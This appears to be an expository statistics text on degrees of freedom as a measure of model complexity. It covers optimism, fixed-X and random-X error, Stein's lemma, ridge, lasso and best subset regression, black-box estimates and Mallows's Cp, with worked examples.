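# Degrees of freedom as a measure of model complexity, with fixed and random test inputs

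## Training error, prediction error and the gap between them

The degrees of freedom of a fitted model measure its complexity, meaning how strongly its predictions adapt to the training data. One degree of freedom corresponds to one parameter of an ordinary least squares regression, which chooses coefficients to minimize the sum of squared errors. A least squares line has two degrees of freedom, one for the intercept and one for the slope. Other methods can have a fractional number, such as 3.7.

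The classical definition of degrees of freedom grew out of work by Bradley Efron and others in the 1980s. It assumes that the model is tested on new observations at the same inputs as its training data. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proposed a version for new inputs. Both versions are based on the fact that a model tends to perform better on its training data than on new data.

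### Two kinds of new case

Suppose there are n pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xᵢ is a list of p features, such as the floor area, age and location of a house. Each response yᵢ is the single number to predict, such as the sale price. The standard model links them by

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where f(x) is the true mean response at input x, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Someone who knew f exactly would still have an average squared miss of σ² on new responses, and no predictor can do better than that. The model also makes the noise independent of the input. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, point out that this is a real restriction, since it excludes noise whose variance changes with the input. Prices of mansions probably do scatter more than prices of small flats.

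A fitting procedure takes the n pairs and returns a predictor f̂, which gives a prediction f̂(x) for any input x. The training error is the average squared miss on the old pairs:

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²

Prediction error is the expected squared miss on new cases, and "new" has two sensible meanings.

Take a drug trial in which the researchers set the doses at 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg, with 25 patients on each, and fit a curve of response against dose. If they run the trial again, the doses will be the same and only the responses will differ. The fixed-X error is the expected squared miss in that repetition. With yᵢ* for a new response at the old input xᵢ, and X for the whole set of training inputs,

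fixed-X error = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ* − f̂(xᵢ))² | X ]

The bar means that X is held fixed. E averages over the noise in the original responses, which affects f̂, and over the noise in the new ones.

An estate agent who fits a price model to last year's sales is in a different position. The next house to come on the market won't match any house in the file on floor area, age and location all at once. Old houses and new house are draws from the same market, so here everything varies: the training inputs, the training responses, the new input x₀ and its price y₀. The random-X error is

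random-X error = E[ (y₀ − f̂(x₀))² ]

Many authors call these two quantities in-sample and out-of-sample error, or speak of fixed and random design.

The word "fixed" is slightly misleading. Rosset and Tibshirani split the fixed-X setting into two assumptions, that the training inputs are not random and that the test inputs match them one for one. They regard the match as the critical assumption for prediction. If the training inputs are random but the test inputs repeat them, estimating the error works in basically the same way. Inputs can also recur without anyone designing them to. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives the example of coarsely recorded data. If a hospital stores age only as "under 65" or "65 and over", patients who differ a good deal will share one input.

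A guarantee about either fixed-X or random-X error does not generally carry over to the other. Extending it requires further assumptions about how the observed inputs relate to the population, as *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) explains. In machine learning, the error of interest is almost always random-X error. Fixed-X work continues, though, including for modern models. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025), for example, treats the inputs as fixed when evaluating opaque machine learning predictors.

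### Why training error is usually too low

*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) explains that training error tends to be too low because the same data are used to fit the model and to check it. Its opening example is a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts from 1969 to 1972. Efron fitted a two-parameter curve (a logistic regression) for the probability of success at each distance. The curve misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks, and he estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. He then fitted the same kind of curve to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random. It misclassified 8, a rate of 0.400, and the estimated shortfall was 0.066. The model still had two parameters, but with a fifth of the data the gap was more than five times as wide.

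This gap, called optimism, is prediction error minus expected training error. Fixed-X optimism uses the fixed-X prediction error, and random-X optimism uses the random-X prediction error.

Suppose f is constant, and the procedure ignores the inputs and predicts the average of the n training responses everywhere. The expected squared error for a new response is the noise variance, σ², plus the variance of the average, σ²/n, so the prediction error is σ²(1 + 1/n). Each training response pulls the average towards itself, which lowers the expected training error to σ²(1 − 1/n). The optimism is therefore 2σ²/n, which for ten observations is a fifth of the noise variance. Half of it arises because the training error is below σ², and the other half because the prediction error is above it. Fixed-X and random-X optimism agree here only because neither f nor the prediction depends on x. For any method,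 the covariances between the training responses and their own predictions determine the fixed-X optimism.

Optimism is an average over possible data sets, so the training error can exceed the true error in a single data set. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 observations each, with yes-or-no responses. The true error rate averaged 0.342 and the training error rate 0.254, but the true rate was higher in only about 80% of the data sets.

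*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) gives a regression example with 20 simulated points, noise variance 2, and a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients. The training error was 1.99. The true error at the same 20 inputs, with new responses, was 2.40, or 21% higher. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from a fit to the other 19 and so estimates random-X error, gave 3.59. This estimate may be unreliable, because one of the 20 points accounted for 40% of it and random-X error is hard to estimate from so few data.

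### Bias, variance and two kinds of predictor

Prediction error has three ingredients. At any input x,

expected squared miss = σ² + bias² + variance

The bias is the difference between the true mean f(x) and the average prediction at x over many repetitions of the training noise. The variance is how much the prediction scatters around that average across those repetitions.

The k-nearest-neighbour method shows both bias and variance. It predicts the average response of the k training points closest to x. With k = 1, the estate agent copies the price of the most similar house, including its noise, and the variance is σ². With k = 25, the variance drops to σ²/25, but the average includes less similar houses, which usually adds bias. The bias also depends on where the agent tests the method. The nearest neighbour of a training house is the house itself, so for k = 1 the bias is exactly zero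 at the training inputs but generally not at a new house. Curth observes that without noise, this predictor would have a fixed-X error of zero but still make errors on new inputs.

Nearest neighbours is an example of a linear smoother, a predictor whose every prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The weights for the n training inputs, one row per input, form an n × n table that statisticians call the smoothing matrix or hat matrix. Multiplying it by the list of responses gives the fitted values. For three training inputs at 1, 2 and 4, and k = 2, the matrix is

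| Prediction at | weight on y₁ | weight on y₂ | weight on y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| x = 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| x = 4 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Each diagonal entry is the weight of a response in its own fitted value, which here is always one half. Least squares is also a linear smoother. A decision tree sorts the data into groups and predicts each group's average. Its predictions are also weighted sums of the responses, but it is not a linear smoother because it uses the responses to form the groups. For this reason, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) treats trees as smoothers with learned weights.

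An interpolator is a predictor that reproduces every training response exactly. The simplest is one-nearest-neighbour, provided no two training inputs coincide, and its hat matrix is the identity. Every interpolator has zero training error and a fixed-X error of exactly 2σ². One σ² comes from the noise in the training responses, which the interpolator reproduces, and the other from the noise in the new responses. Interpolators can differ enormously at new inputs.

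### What there is to count

For least squares with fewer features than observations, the number of coefficients measures the model's complexity. It is harder to say how many parameters a method effectively uses when it has no coefficients, or more coefficients than observations.

A nearest-neighbour predictor has no coefficients, yet it follows the data far more closely with k = 1 than with k = 50. When a regression has more features than observations, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest norm (the shortest vector). Curth and colleagues prove that, with n observations, this solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on just n features, which a preliminary step builds from the inputs without using the responses. Raising the number of coefficients from 2n to 10n changes those features but not their number.

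Their experiments with trees support a similar point about what a raw parameter count includes. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they varied the number of leaves (final groups) per tree separately from the number of trees in an averaged ensemble. Both add parameters, but they affected test error differently. When the trees grew more leaves and their number stayed fixed, test error followed a U or an L shape. Adding trees with a fixed number of leaves lowered the error until it roughly levelled off. A total count of leaves combines the two, so it is of little use for predicting how the ensemble will behave.

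Learning theory has its own answers to the question of complexity, and they measure a different object. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension belongs to a class of yes-or-no rules. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For rules that split the plane along a straight line it is three. Rademacher complexity also covers classes of real-valued functions. Flip a fair coin for each training input to get signs s₁, …, sₙ equal to +1 or −1, and find the function g in the class that lines up with them best:

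Rademacher complexity = E[ sup over g of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) describes Rademacher complexity as a measure of how strongly some function in the class can correlate with noise. For functions with values between 0 and 1, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that with high probability the true error of every function in the class exceeds its training error by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

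Degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure on a particular data distribution. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Least squares and ridge regression both fit linear functions, so a measure of that function class assigns them the same complexity, even though they behave quite differently. With ten orthonormal features (uncorrelated and scaled to unit length) and λ = 4, ridge regression shrinks every least squares coefficient to a fifth of its size, so each fitted value responds a fifth as strongly to its own observation. The classical degrees of freedom are therefore 10 for least squares and 2 for ridge.

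The example is right, but it is a little unfair to Rademacher complexity. The class of all linear functions, with no limit on the coefficients, has infinite complexity. Bartlett and Mendelson show that doubling every function in a class doubles its complexity, but doubling every linear function gives back the same class. Two methods can therefore both have infinite complexity and still be very different. A theorist would first restrict the class. If the coefficient vector has norm at most B and the inputs have norm at most r, *Mathematics of Data Science* gives an upper bound of Br/√n, which does not involve the number of features. Ridge regression satisfies such a restriction. Its objective equals Σyᵢ² when all coefficients are zero, so the minimum is no larger, and the solution has norm at most √(Σyᵢ²/λ). If the responses are bounded, a larger penalty λ therefore gives a smaller class and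 a smaller bound.

So class-based measures can reflect the penalty once somebody has translated it into a class. The choice of class matters a lot, because one function belongs to many classes and does not by itself determine which is relevant. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the example of a cubic polynomial in arithmetic modulo 19, which belongs both to the class of all polynomials up to degree three, with 130,321 members, and to a class of 361 members with the two leading terms fixed in advance.

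Degrees of freedom are a property of the fitting procedure, not of the function it returns. A procedure that returns the same cubic whatever the data has zero optimism and zero degrees of freedom, while one that arrived at that cubic by fitting four coefficients has more. Degrees of freedom describe the average gap for one procedure on one distribution, so they don't provide the guarantee of a class bound, which covers every function in the class at once, including the one that fits the training data best. Ebtekar and colleagues write that, after much investigation, it remains unclear whether explanations of that kind apply to practical neural networks.

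## The classical definition: how far fitted values follow their own data

Write ŷᵢ for the fitted value f̂(xᵢ), the prediction at the i-th training input. The classical degrees of freedom add up how strongly each response and its own fitted value move together:

degrees of freedom = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ | X)

The covariance is over many repetitions of the training noise, with the inputs X held fixed. Dividing it by σ² gives the slope of a regression of ŷᵢ on yᵢ across those repetitions. If noise raises the recorded price of one house by £10,000 and its fitted price rises by £2,000 on average, that house contributes 0.2 degrees of freedom. A procedure that predicts the average training response everywhere gives each response a weight of 1/n in its own fitted value. The n contributions add up to one, matching the single parameter the procedure estimates.

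The term "degrees of freedom" is older than the covariance definition and originally meant the number of dimensions in which a random vector can vary, as Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2017) explain in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*. When least squares fits p features to n observations, the fitted values vary in p dimensions and the residuals in the remaining n − p. Here p is also the number of free coefficients, the total variance of the fitted values in units of σ², and a measure of the optimism. These quantities differ for other methods, where the covariance definition still measures the optimism.

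### The optimism theorem

Efron proved the link for yes-or-no responses and then extended it to other kinds. For squared error the proof takes a few lines, which Janson and colleagues write out. Let μᵢ = f(xᵢ) be the true mean at the i-th input, and let yᵢ* be a new response there. Split the miss into two parts:

yᵢ* − ŷᵢ = (yᵢ* − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Squaring this and taking expectations gives σ² from the first part, E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² from the second, and a cross term, 2E[(yᵢ* − μᵢ)(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)]. The cross term is zero, because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training data. So

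E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The same split works for the old response yᵢ, but there the cross term survives, because ŷᵢ depends on yᵢ. It equals −2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), which gives

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the n observations gives the theorem:

fixed-X optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ | X) = (2σ²/n) × degrees of freedom

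The proof does not depend on how the procedure computes ŷᵢ, so the procedure can be nonlinear, jump abruptly as the data change, or search through thousands of candidate models. It can also be badly biased, because the term containing the bias, E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)², appears in both lines and cancels. This cancellation requires the test inputs to be the same as the training inputs.

The noise must have zero mean and finite variance, but it doesn't have to be normally distributed. Equal variances are needed only for the last step, which divides every covariance by the same σ².

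The theorem also extends beyond squared error. For yes-or-no responses, statisticians often use the deviance, which penalises a predicted probability more heavily the more confidently wrong it is. The covariance is then taken between each response and the log-odds of its predicted probability. In large samples these covariances add up to roughly the number of coefficients, and Akaike's information criterion, a common score for comparing models, uses that number as its penalty. The approximation can be rough. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes simulations based on 200 transplant patients, in which the estimated sum of covariances for a logistic regression with 17 coefficients averaged 23.08.

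### Least squares and other linear smoothers

The fitted values of a linear smoother are ŷ = Hy, where H is the hat matrix. Because the noise is independent across responses, only the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value contributes to their covariance, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. Dividing by σ² and summing over i gives the degrees of freedom, which equal the trace of H. The two-nearest-neighbour matrix for inputs at 1, 2 and 4 had ½ in each diagonal position, so that predictor has 1.5 degrees of freedom. In general, a k-nearest-neighbour predictor with n distinct inputs has n/k degrees of freedom.

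For least squares with p linearly independent features, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X now stands for the n × p table of features. This matrix projects the responses onto the space that the features span. A trace doesn't change when the first matrix in a product moves to the end, so

trace(H) = trace((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = trace(I) = p

where I is the p × p identity matrix. A straight line fitted at the inputs 1, 2 and 4 has the diagonal entries 10/14, 5/14 and 13/14. The fit follows the observation at x = 4 most closely, because that point is far from the other two. Moving the inputs changes the three shares, but they always add up to 2.

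Ridge regression has the hat matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and its degrees of freedom are

Σⱼ eⱼ / (eⱼ + λ)

The numbers e₁, …, eₚ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each measures how widely the training inputs spread along one of p perpendicular directions in feature space. Ridge regression multiplies the least squares fit along each direction by eⱼ/(eⱼ + λ), so the formula adds up what is left of each parameter. Here is an example with four features:

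| Eigenvalue | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 2.52 | 1.48 |

The model has four coefficients in every column. The penalty mainly affects the directions in which the inputs hardly vary, where least squares estimates are least reliable. With 50 observations, the fixed-X optimism is 0.16σ² for least squares, 0.10σ² for λ = 4 and 0.06σ² for λ = 25.

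The total variance of the fitted values is σ² times the sum of the squared shrinkage factors. For λ = 4, dividing this variance by σ² gives 1.96, compared with 2.52 degrees of freedom. The two counts agree for least squares only because its shrinkage factors are all one.

### From covariances to derivatives

A procedure that is not a linear smoother has no hat matrix from which to compute its degrees of freedom. An analyst also cannot calculate the covariances directly from one data set. Tibshirani and Taylor (2012) point out in *Degrees of Freedom in Lasso Problems* that the obvious estimates require either the true means μᵢ, which the analyst is trying to find, or the average fitted values, which depend on those means.

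Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, found a way around this for normally distributed noise. His lemma concerns a normal variable y with mean μ and variance σ², and a function g:

Cov(y, g(y)) = σ² E[g′(y)]

This follows from the form of the normal density φ, whose derivative is φ′(y) = −(y − μ)φ(y)/σ². The covariance is the integral of (y − μ)g(y)φ(y), so it equals −σ² times the integral of g(y)φ′(y). Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to g and removes the minus sign, which gives σ² times the integral of g′(y)φ(y). The boundary terms vanish as long as g doesn't grow too fast.

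Applying the lemma to each response in turn, with the others held fixed, gives

degrees of freedom = E[ Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ | X ]

For a linear smoother each derivative is Hᵢᵢ, so this is the trace formula again. For other procedures, the sum of the derivatives at the observed data is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom, and it doesn't involve the unknown means. Combined with the optimism theorem, it gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) of the fixed-X error:

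training error + (2σ²/n) Σᵢ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ

The analyst still has to know the noise variance or estimate it separately.

The lemma requires g to be weakly differentiable, which roughly means that its graph can have corners but no jumps. To see why, suppose a single response y has true mean 0 and noise variance 1. Hard thresholding predicts y if y is more than 1.41 away from zero, and 0 otherwise. Soft thresholding also predicts 0 for the small values, but moves the larger ones 1.41 closer to zero, so its prediction never jumps.

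Both rules have derivative 1 when y is beyond the threshold, which happens with probability 0.157, and derivative 0 otherwise, so the expected derivative is 0.157 for both. This equals the degrees of freedom for soft thresholding. Hard thresholding has 0.572 degrees of freedom, calculated directly from the covariance. The expected derivative is lower because hard thresholding's prediction jumps from 0 to 1.41 at the threshold, and the derivative on either side does not include that jump.

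### The lasso

The lasso minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Unlike the ridge penalty, this one sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects features as well as shrinking their coefficients. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "Degrees of Freedom" of the Lasso*, proved that

degrees of freedom = E[number of nonzero coefficients]

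If the noise is normal, the features are linearly independent and λ is fixed in advance, the number of nonzero coefficients in a single fit is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom.

This simple answer is surprising because using the responses to select features normally adds degrees of freedom. Zou and colleagues give the example of an analyst who finds the feature most strongly correlated with the response and then fits a regression on that feature alone. The final model has one coefficient, but the procedure has more than one degree of freedom because of the search. The lasso also uses the responses to select features, but it shrinks the coefficients it keeps, and the effects of selection and shrinkage cancel.

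The cancellation is easiest to see with orthonormal features, where the lasso applies soft thresholding to each least squares coefficient. Suppose none of ten features is related to the response, and the threshold is 1.41 standard errors. The lasso keeps 1.57 features on average and has 1.57 degrees of freedom. Hard thresholding, which keeps the same features but does not shrink their coefficients, has 5.72 degrees of freedom.

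For features that are not orthonormal, the proof relies on Stein's lemma. A small enough change in the responses almost never changes which coefficients are nonzero, or their signs. The lasso fit then moves exactly like a least squares fit on the selected features, because the shrinkage subtracts a constant. The derivatives therefore add up to the number of selected features. The fit also has no jumps, since a feature's coefficient grows from zero when it enters the model.

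Zou and colleagues checked the result by simulation, using ten measurements from a diabetes study plus their squares and interactions, for 64 features in all. They took the least squares fit to the real responses as the truth, generated new responses from it, and estimated the covariances directly. The estimates agreed closely with the average number of nonzero coefficients.

When features outnumber observations, they can't all be linearly independent, and several lasso solutions may give the same fit with different numbers of nonzero coefficients. Tibshirani and Taylor showed that the degrees of freedom are then the expected rank of the selected features, where the rank is the number that are linearly independent. With probability one, every solution gives the same rank. Tibshirani and Taylor also proved similar results for related penalties. The fused lasso, for example, penalises differences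 between neighbouring coefficients so that many of them become equal. When the features are linearly independent, its degrees of freedom are the expected number of groups of equal coefficients.

Trying many values of λ and keeping the one that looks best is a different procedure from the one in the theorem, and the number of nonzero coefficients does not account for the search.

### Perturbing a black box

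For a boosted ensemble of trees or a commercial program, nobody may be able to write down the derivatives. In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye proposed generalised degrees of freedom, which require only the ability to run the procedure again. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, describe the algorithm:

1. Add a small amount of random noise to the training responses, leaving the inputs alone.
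2. Refit the model from scratch and record the new fitted values.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. For each observation, regress its recorded fitted values on its perturbed responses, and note the slope.
5. Add up the slopes.

Each slope estimates how much a fitted value changes when its own response changes by one unit. The noise added to the other observations also changes the fitted value, but because it is independent of the noise added to this observation, it makes the slope less precise without biasing it.

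The procedure has to include every step that depends on the responses. If the analyst selects features before fitting, the selection has to run again on each perturbed data set. The algorithm can then measure the effect of the search, which the final number of coefficients does not reflect.

Hauenstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on 250 simulated observations with normal noise. For a linear model, the estimated degrees of freedom matched the number of independent coefficients. They added noise with a standard deviation of an eighth, a quarter or half that of the responses, and the choice made little difference unless they perturbed many observations at once. The estimates stabilized after about 100 runs, which required 25,000 model fits.

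Their estimates for random forests centred on zero, and they suggest this was because the forest's own randomness had a larger effect than the perturbations. This is unconvincing, because independent randomness should make the slopes noisier without pulling their average to zero. The fitted values may instead have been out-of-bag predictions, which for each observation use only the trees that did not train on it. The R package they used returns out-of-bag predictions by default, and an observation's prediction barely changes when its own response changes.

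The algorithm did worse on yes-or-no data, where the only way to perturb a response is to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. For two of the five methods, the estimate varied by a factor of two depending on how many responses they flipped at a time. They concluded that cross-validation required less computation and was more robust for comparing models.

An analyst can also estimate the covariances with a parametric bootstrap. She generates artificial responses from a fitted model, with noise of realistic size, refits the procedure to each artificial data set, and calculates the covariances between responses and fitted values. In the transplant simulations, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* compared the resulting error estimates with those from cross-validation. The typical distance from the true error was 71% as large for the bootstrap as for cross-validation. The comparison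 favoured the bootstrap because its artificial data came from a model of the same form as the truth. A wrong model would have made its estimates less accurate.

Ye's measure can rank models in the opposite order to a parameter count. Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, applied it to bagging, which fits trees to resampled copies of the data and averages their predictions. On a problem with two input features, the bagged ensemble had fewer generalised degrees of freedom than a single one of its trees.

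### Degrees of freedom as a penalty

The oldest use of the count is to correct the training error. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, considered an analyst choosing which features to include in a least squares regression. He assumed that the inputs were fixed by design, not sampled from a population. By the optimism theorem, an unbiased estimate of the fixed-X error for a model with p coefficients is

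training error + 2σ²p/n

The Cp statistic expresses the same estimate on a different scale. If RSS is the sum of squared errors on the training data and σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually from the model with all the features, then

Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

A model with no bias has an expected RSS of (n − p)σ², so its Cp should be close to p. A much larger value suggests that the model has left out something important.

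Suppose that n = 100 and σ̂² = 4. A model with 5 coefficients has an RSS of 392, and one with 12 coefficients has an RSS of 364. The larger model has the lower training error, 3.64 compared with 3.92. Its penalty is 0.96, compared with 0.40 for the smaller model, so its estimated prediction error is higher, 4.60 compared with 4.32. Its Cp is also higher, 15 compared with 8.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a particular data set. For the fourth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 simulated points, with five coefficients and a noise variance of 2, the penalty is 1.00, but the actual gap between training error and true error was only 0.41. In Efron's simulations with yes-or-no responses, the estimated optimism had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual gap, so the estimates tended to be highest for the data sets where the gap was smallest.

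Cp nevertheless estimates fixed-X error well. When Efron fitted straight lines to 20 small data sets, the mean squared error of Cp as an estimate of fixed-X error was 0.35, compared with 1.60 for leave-one-out cross-validation. Both estimated random-X error poorly, with mean squared errors of 1.71 for Cp and 1.47 for cross-validation.

The same penalty works for any linear smoother if the trace of the hat matrix replaces p. Mallows used this version to choose the ridge parameter for a data set with ten features. Hoerl and Kennard, who invented ridge regression, had recommended a value between 0.2 and 0.3 for these data, but Mallows's plot indicated a value nearer 0.02.

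Mallows advised against automatically choosing the subset of features with the lowest Cp. Adding a feature changes Cp by 2 − t², where t is the feature's t-statistic (its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error). When the features are uncorrelated, minimising Cp therefore keeps every feature whose t-statistic is beyond ±1.41. An irrelevant feature has a 15.7% chance of being kept. Mallows calculated that in large samples, the expected squared error of the fitted values around the true means can be as much as 65% higher under this rule than if the analyst had kept all the features. The worst case is when all the true coefficients are about 1.9 standard errors from zero, because the rule then often discards features that matter.

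This selection rule is hard thresholding, so the number of coefficients it keeps understates its degrees of freedom. If an analyst applies it to ten irrelevant features and reports the Cp of the selected model, the penalty covers 1.57 parameters on average, but the procedure has 5.72 degrees of freedom, so the reported error will tend to be too low.

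## Where the classical count exceeds the sample size or stops separating models

When hard thresholding selected from ten irrelevant features, it had more degrees of freedom than nonzero coefficients, but fewer than the 10 of a regression on all the features. Janson and colleagues show that a procedure that keeps only some of the features can have more degrees of freedom than one that keeps them all, even though it is more restricted. Its degrees of freedom can be arbitrarily large, even with only two observations.

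### One fitted number, 6.6 degrees of freedom

Suppose two responses have the same true mean A and independent normal noise with variance 1. A rule fits the larger response exactly and sets the other fitted value to zero. For large A, this is best subset regression with two features, one for each observation, and a subset size of one. Best subset regression tries every subset of features of a given size and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

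Janson and colleagues describe an intuitive argument that the rule's degrees of freedom must lie between 1 and 2. The rule fits one number but uses the data to choose which, so it should have more than 1. Keeping both responses gives exactly 2, and the rule is more restricted than that, so it should have fewer than 2.

The argument is wrong. The noise has mean zero, so the covariance between a response and its fitted value is the expected product of the noise and the fitted value. Let M be the larger of the two noise values. The rule's nonzero fitted value is A + M, and the other contributes nothing, so

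degrees of freedom = E[M(A + M)] = A·E[M] + E[M²] = A/√π + 1

The larger of two independent standard normal values averages 1/√π, or about 0.564. Its square averages 1, because the two squares add up to 2 on average, and the distributions of the larger and smaller values are mirror images around zero, so their squares have the same average.

The rule has 6.64 degrees of freedom at A = 10 and 5,643 at A = 10,000. For A = 10,000, Janson and colleagues obtained about 5,630 from 100,000 simulated data sets, with a standard error of 26. Classical degrees of freedom have no upper limit, unlike the random-X version, which has one near the sample size.

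The errors at A = 10 show where the 6.64 comes from:

| Rule | Expected training error | Fixed-X error | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first response | 50.50 | 51.50 | 1 |
| Keep the larger response | 44.86 | 51.50 | 6.64 |
| Keep both responses | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |

With two observations and unit noise, the optimism equals the degrees of freedom. Choosing the larger response lowers the expected training error by 5.64 but doesn't improve the predictions, because the two true means are equal, so it makes no difference which response the rule keeps.

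### Jumps in the fitted values

If the second response is 10.2 and the first rises from 10.1 to 10.3, the first fitted value jumps from 0 to 10.3. Stein's lemma does not cover such jumps. In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) extended it by adding a term for them:

Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σ² = E[∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ] + (1/σ) E[ Σ height of jump × φ((δ − μᵢ)/σ) ]

The sum runs over the points δ where ŷᵢ jumps as yᵢ changes with the other responses fixed, and φ is the standard normal density. A jump therefore adds more to the sum if it is larger or closer to the true mean.

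When the rule keeps the larger response, the derivatives add up to 1. The first fitted value jumps from 0 to y₂ as y₁ passes y₂, which contributes A/(2√π) on average, and the second fitted value contributes the same. In the earlier hard-thresholding example, the two jumps, each 1.41 high, account for the 0.415 degrees of freedom that the expected derivative leaves out.

The jumps add less to the degrees of freedom when the choice is rarely close. The same rule has 3.1 degrees of freedom when the true means are 9 and 11, and 1.1 when they are 8 and 12.

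This makes the degrees of freedom hard to estimate. In the example with two means of 10, the derivatives add up to 1 in every data set. A parametric bootstrap that generates data from the selected fit also gives about 1, because it sets one of the means to zero and so the same choice is made every time. Generating data around both observed responses is better, but the estimate still averages 5.0 instead of 6.64.

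Janson and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Consider a procedure that minimises the training error over a closed set of permitted fitted values. The set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If it isn't convex, some point has two nearest points in the set. If the true means lie at that point, even slight noise determines which of two distant fits the procedure selects. As σ shrinks, the distance between the fits stays the same, so the covariance falls only in proportion to σ. The definition divides the covariance by σ², so the degrees of freedom grow without limit.

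Hansen and Sokol (2014), in *Degrees of freedom for nonlinear least squares estimation*, prove that for such procedures the expected sum of the derivatives never exceeds the degrees of freedom. The two are equal if the set is convex. If it isn't, Stein's method tends to underestimate the prediction error. They also show that with two observations whose true means are both zero, best subset regression that keeps whichever response is further from zero has 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 degrees of freedom, so the intuitive range of 1 to 2 is correct in this case.

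### The cost of searching

Tibshirani defined search degrees of freedom as the part of the total degrees of freedom that comes from choosing the features. For best subset regression, it is the total minus the expected number of features selected. In one simulation with 20 observations and ten correlated features, a best subset fit with slightly fewer than three coefficients on average had about nine degrees of freedom, so roughly six came from the search.

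With orthonormal features, the version of best subset regression that charges a fixed penalty per feature is hard thresholding, and Tibshirani derived an exact formula for it. If the noise variance is 1 and the threshold is t, each feature adds t times the density of its estimated coefficient at t and −t. Here are some values for 100 observations and 100 features:

| True coefficients | Average number selected | Search degrees of freedom | Total |
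|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 31.7 | 48.4 | 80.1 |
| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 5 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 10 | about 0 | about 10 |
| All equal to 8 | 50 | 319 | 369 |

If all the coefficients are zero, the search adds the most degrees of freedom when it selects 31.7 features on average, although there are more subsets of size 50 than of any other size. Tibshirani had no fully satisfying intuitive explanation for this, but the jumps may explain it. Raising the threshold t makes each jump higher but less likely to matter. The product tφ(t) is greatest at t = 1, and 31.7% of the estimates exceed that threshold in absolute value.

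When ten coefficients are large, choosing which ten features to keep adds almost no degrees of freedom, because the procedure finds the same ten every time. Choosing five adds far more, because many subsets of the ten fit almost equally well and the noise determines which one is selected. In the last row, an extreme case of this, the procedure keeps half of the features on average but has 369 degrees of freedom, compared with 100 for least squares on all of them.

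The lasso also searches among the features. To measure the search degrees of freedom, Tibshirani refits the selected features by least squares and subtracts their expected number from the degrees of freedom of the refitted model. For orthonormal features, the result is the same as for best subset regression with the same average number of features. The lasso's total degrees of freedom are lower only because it shrinks the coefficients, which exactly offsets the search. In the adaptive lasso, the penalty on each coefficient depends on the data, and *Degrees of Freedom in Penalized Regression* (2025) explains that the number of nonzero coefficients is then not enough to determine the degrees of freedom.

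Decision trees search for both a feature and a cutpoint at every split. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, extended the idea of search degrees of freedom to trees by subtracting the number of leaves from the total. In their simulations with 100 observations, a tree with two leaves had 5.7 degrees of freedom when there was one feature to split on and 9.9 when there were ten. Trees with 16 leaves had 29.0 with one feature and 48.5 with ten.

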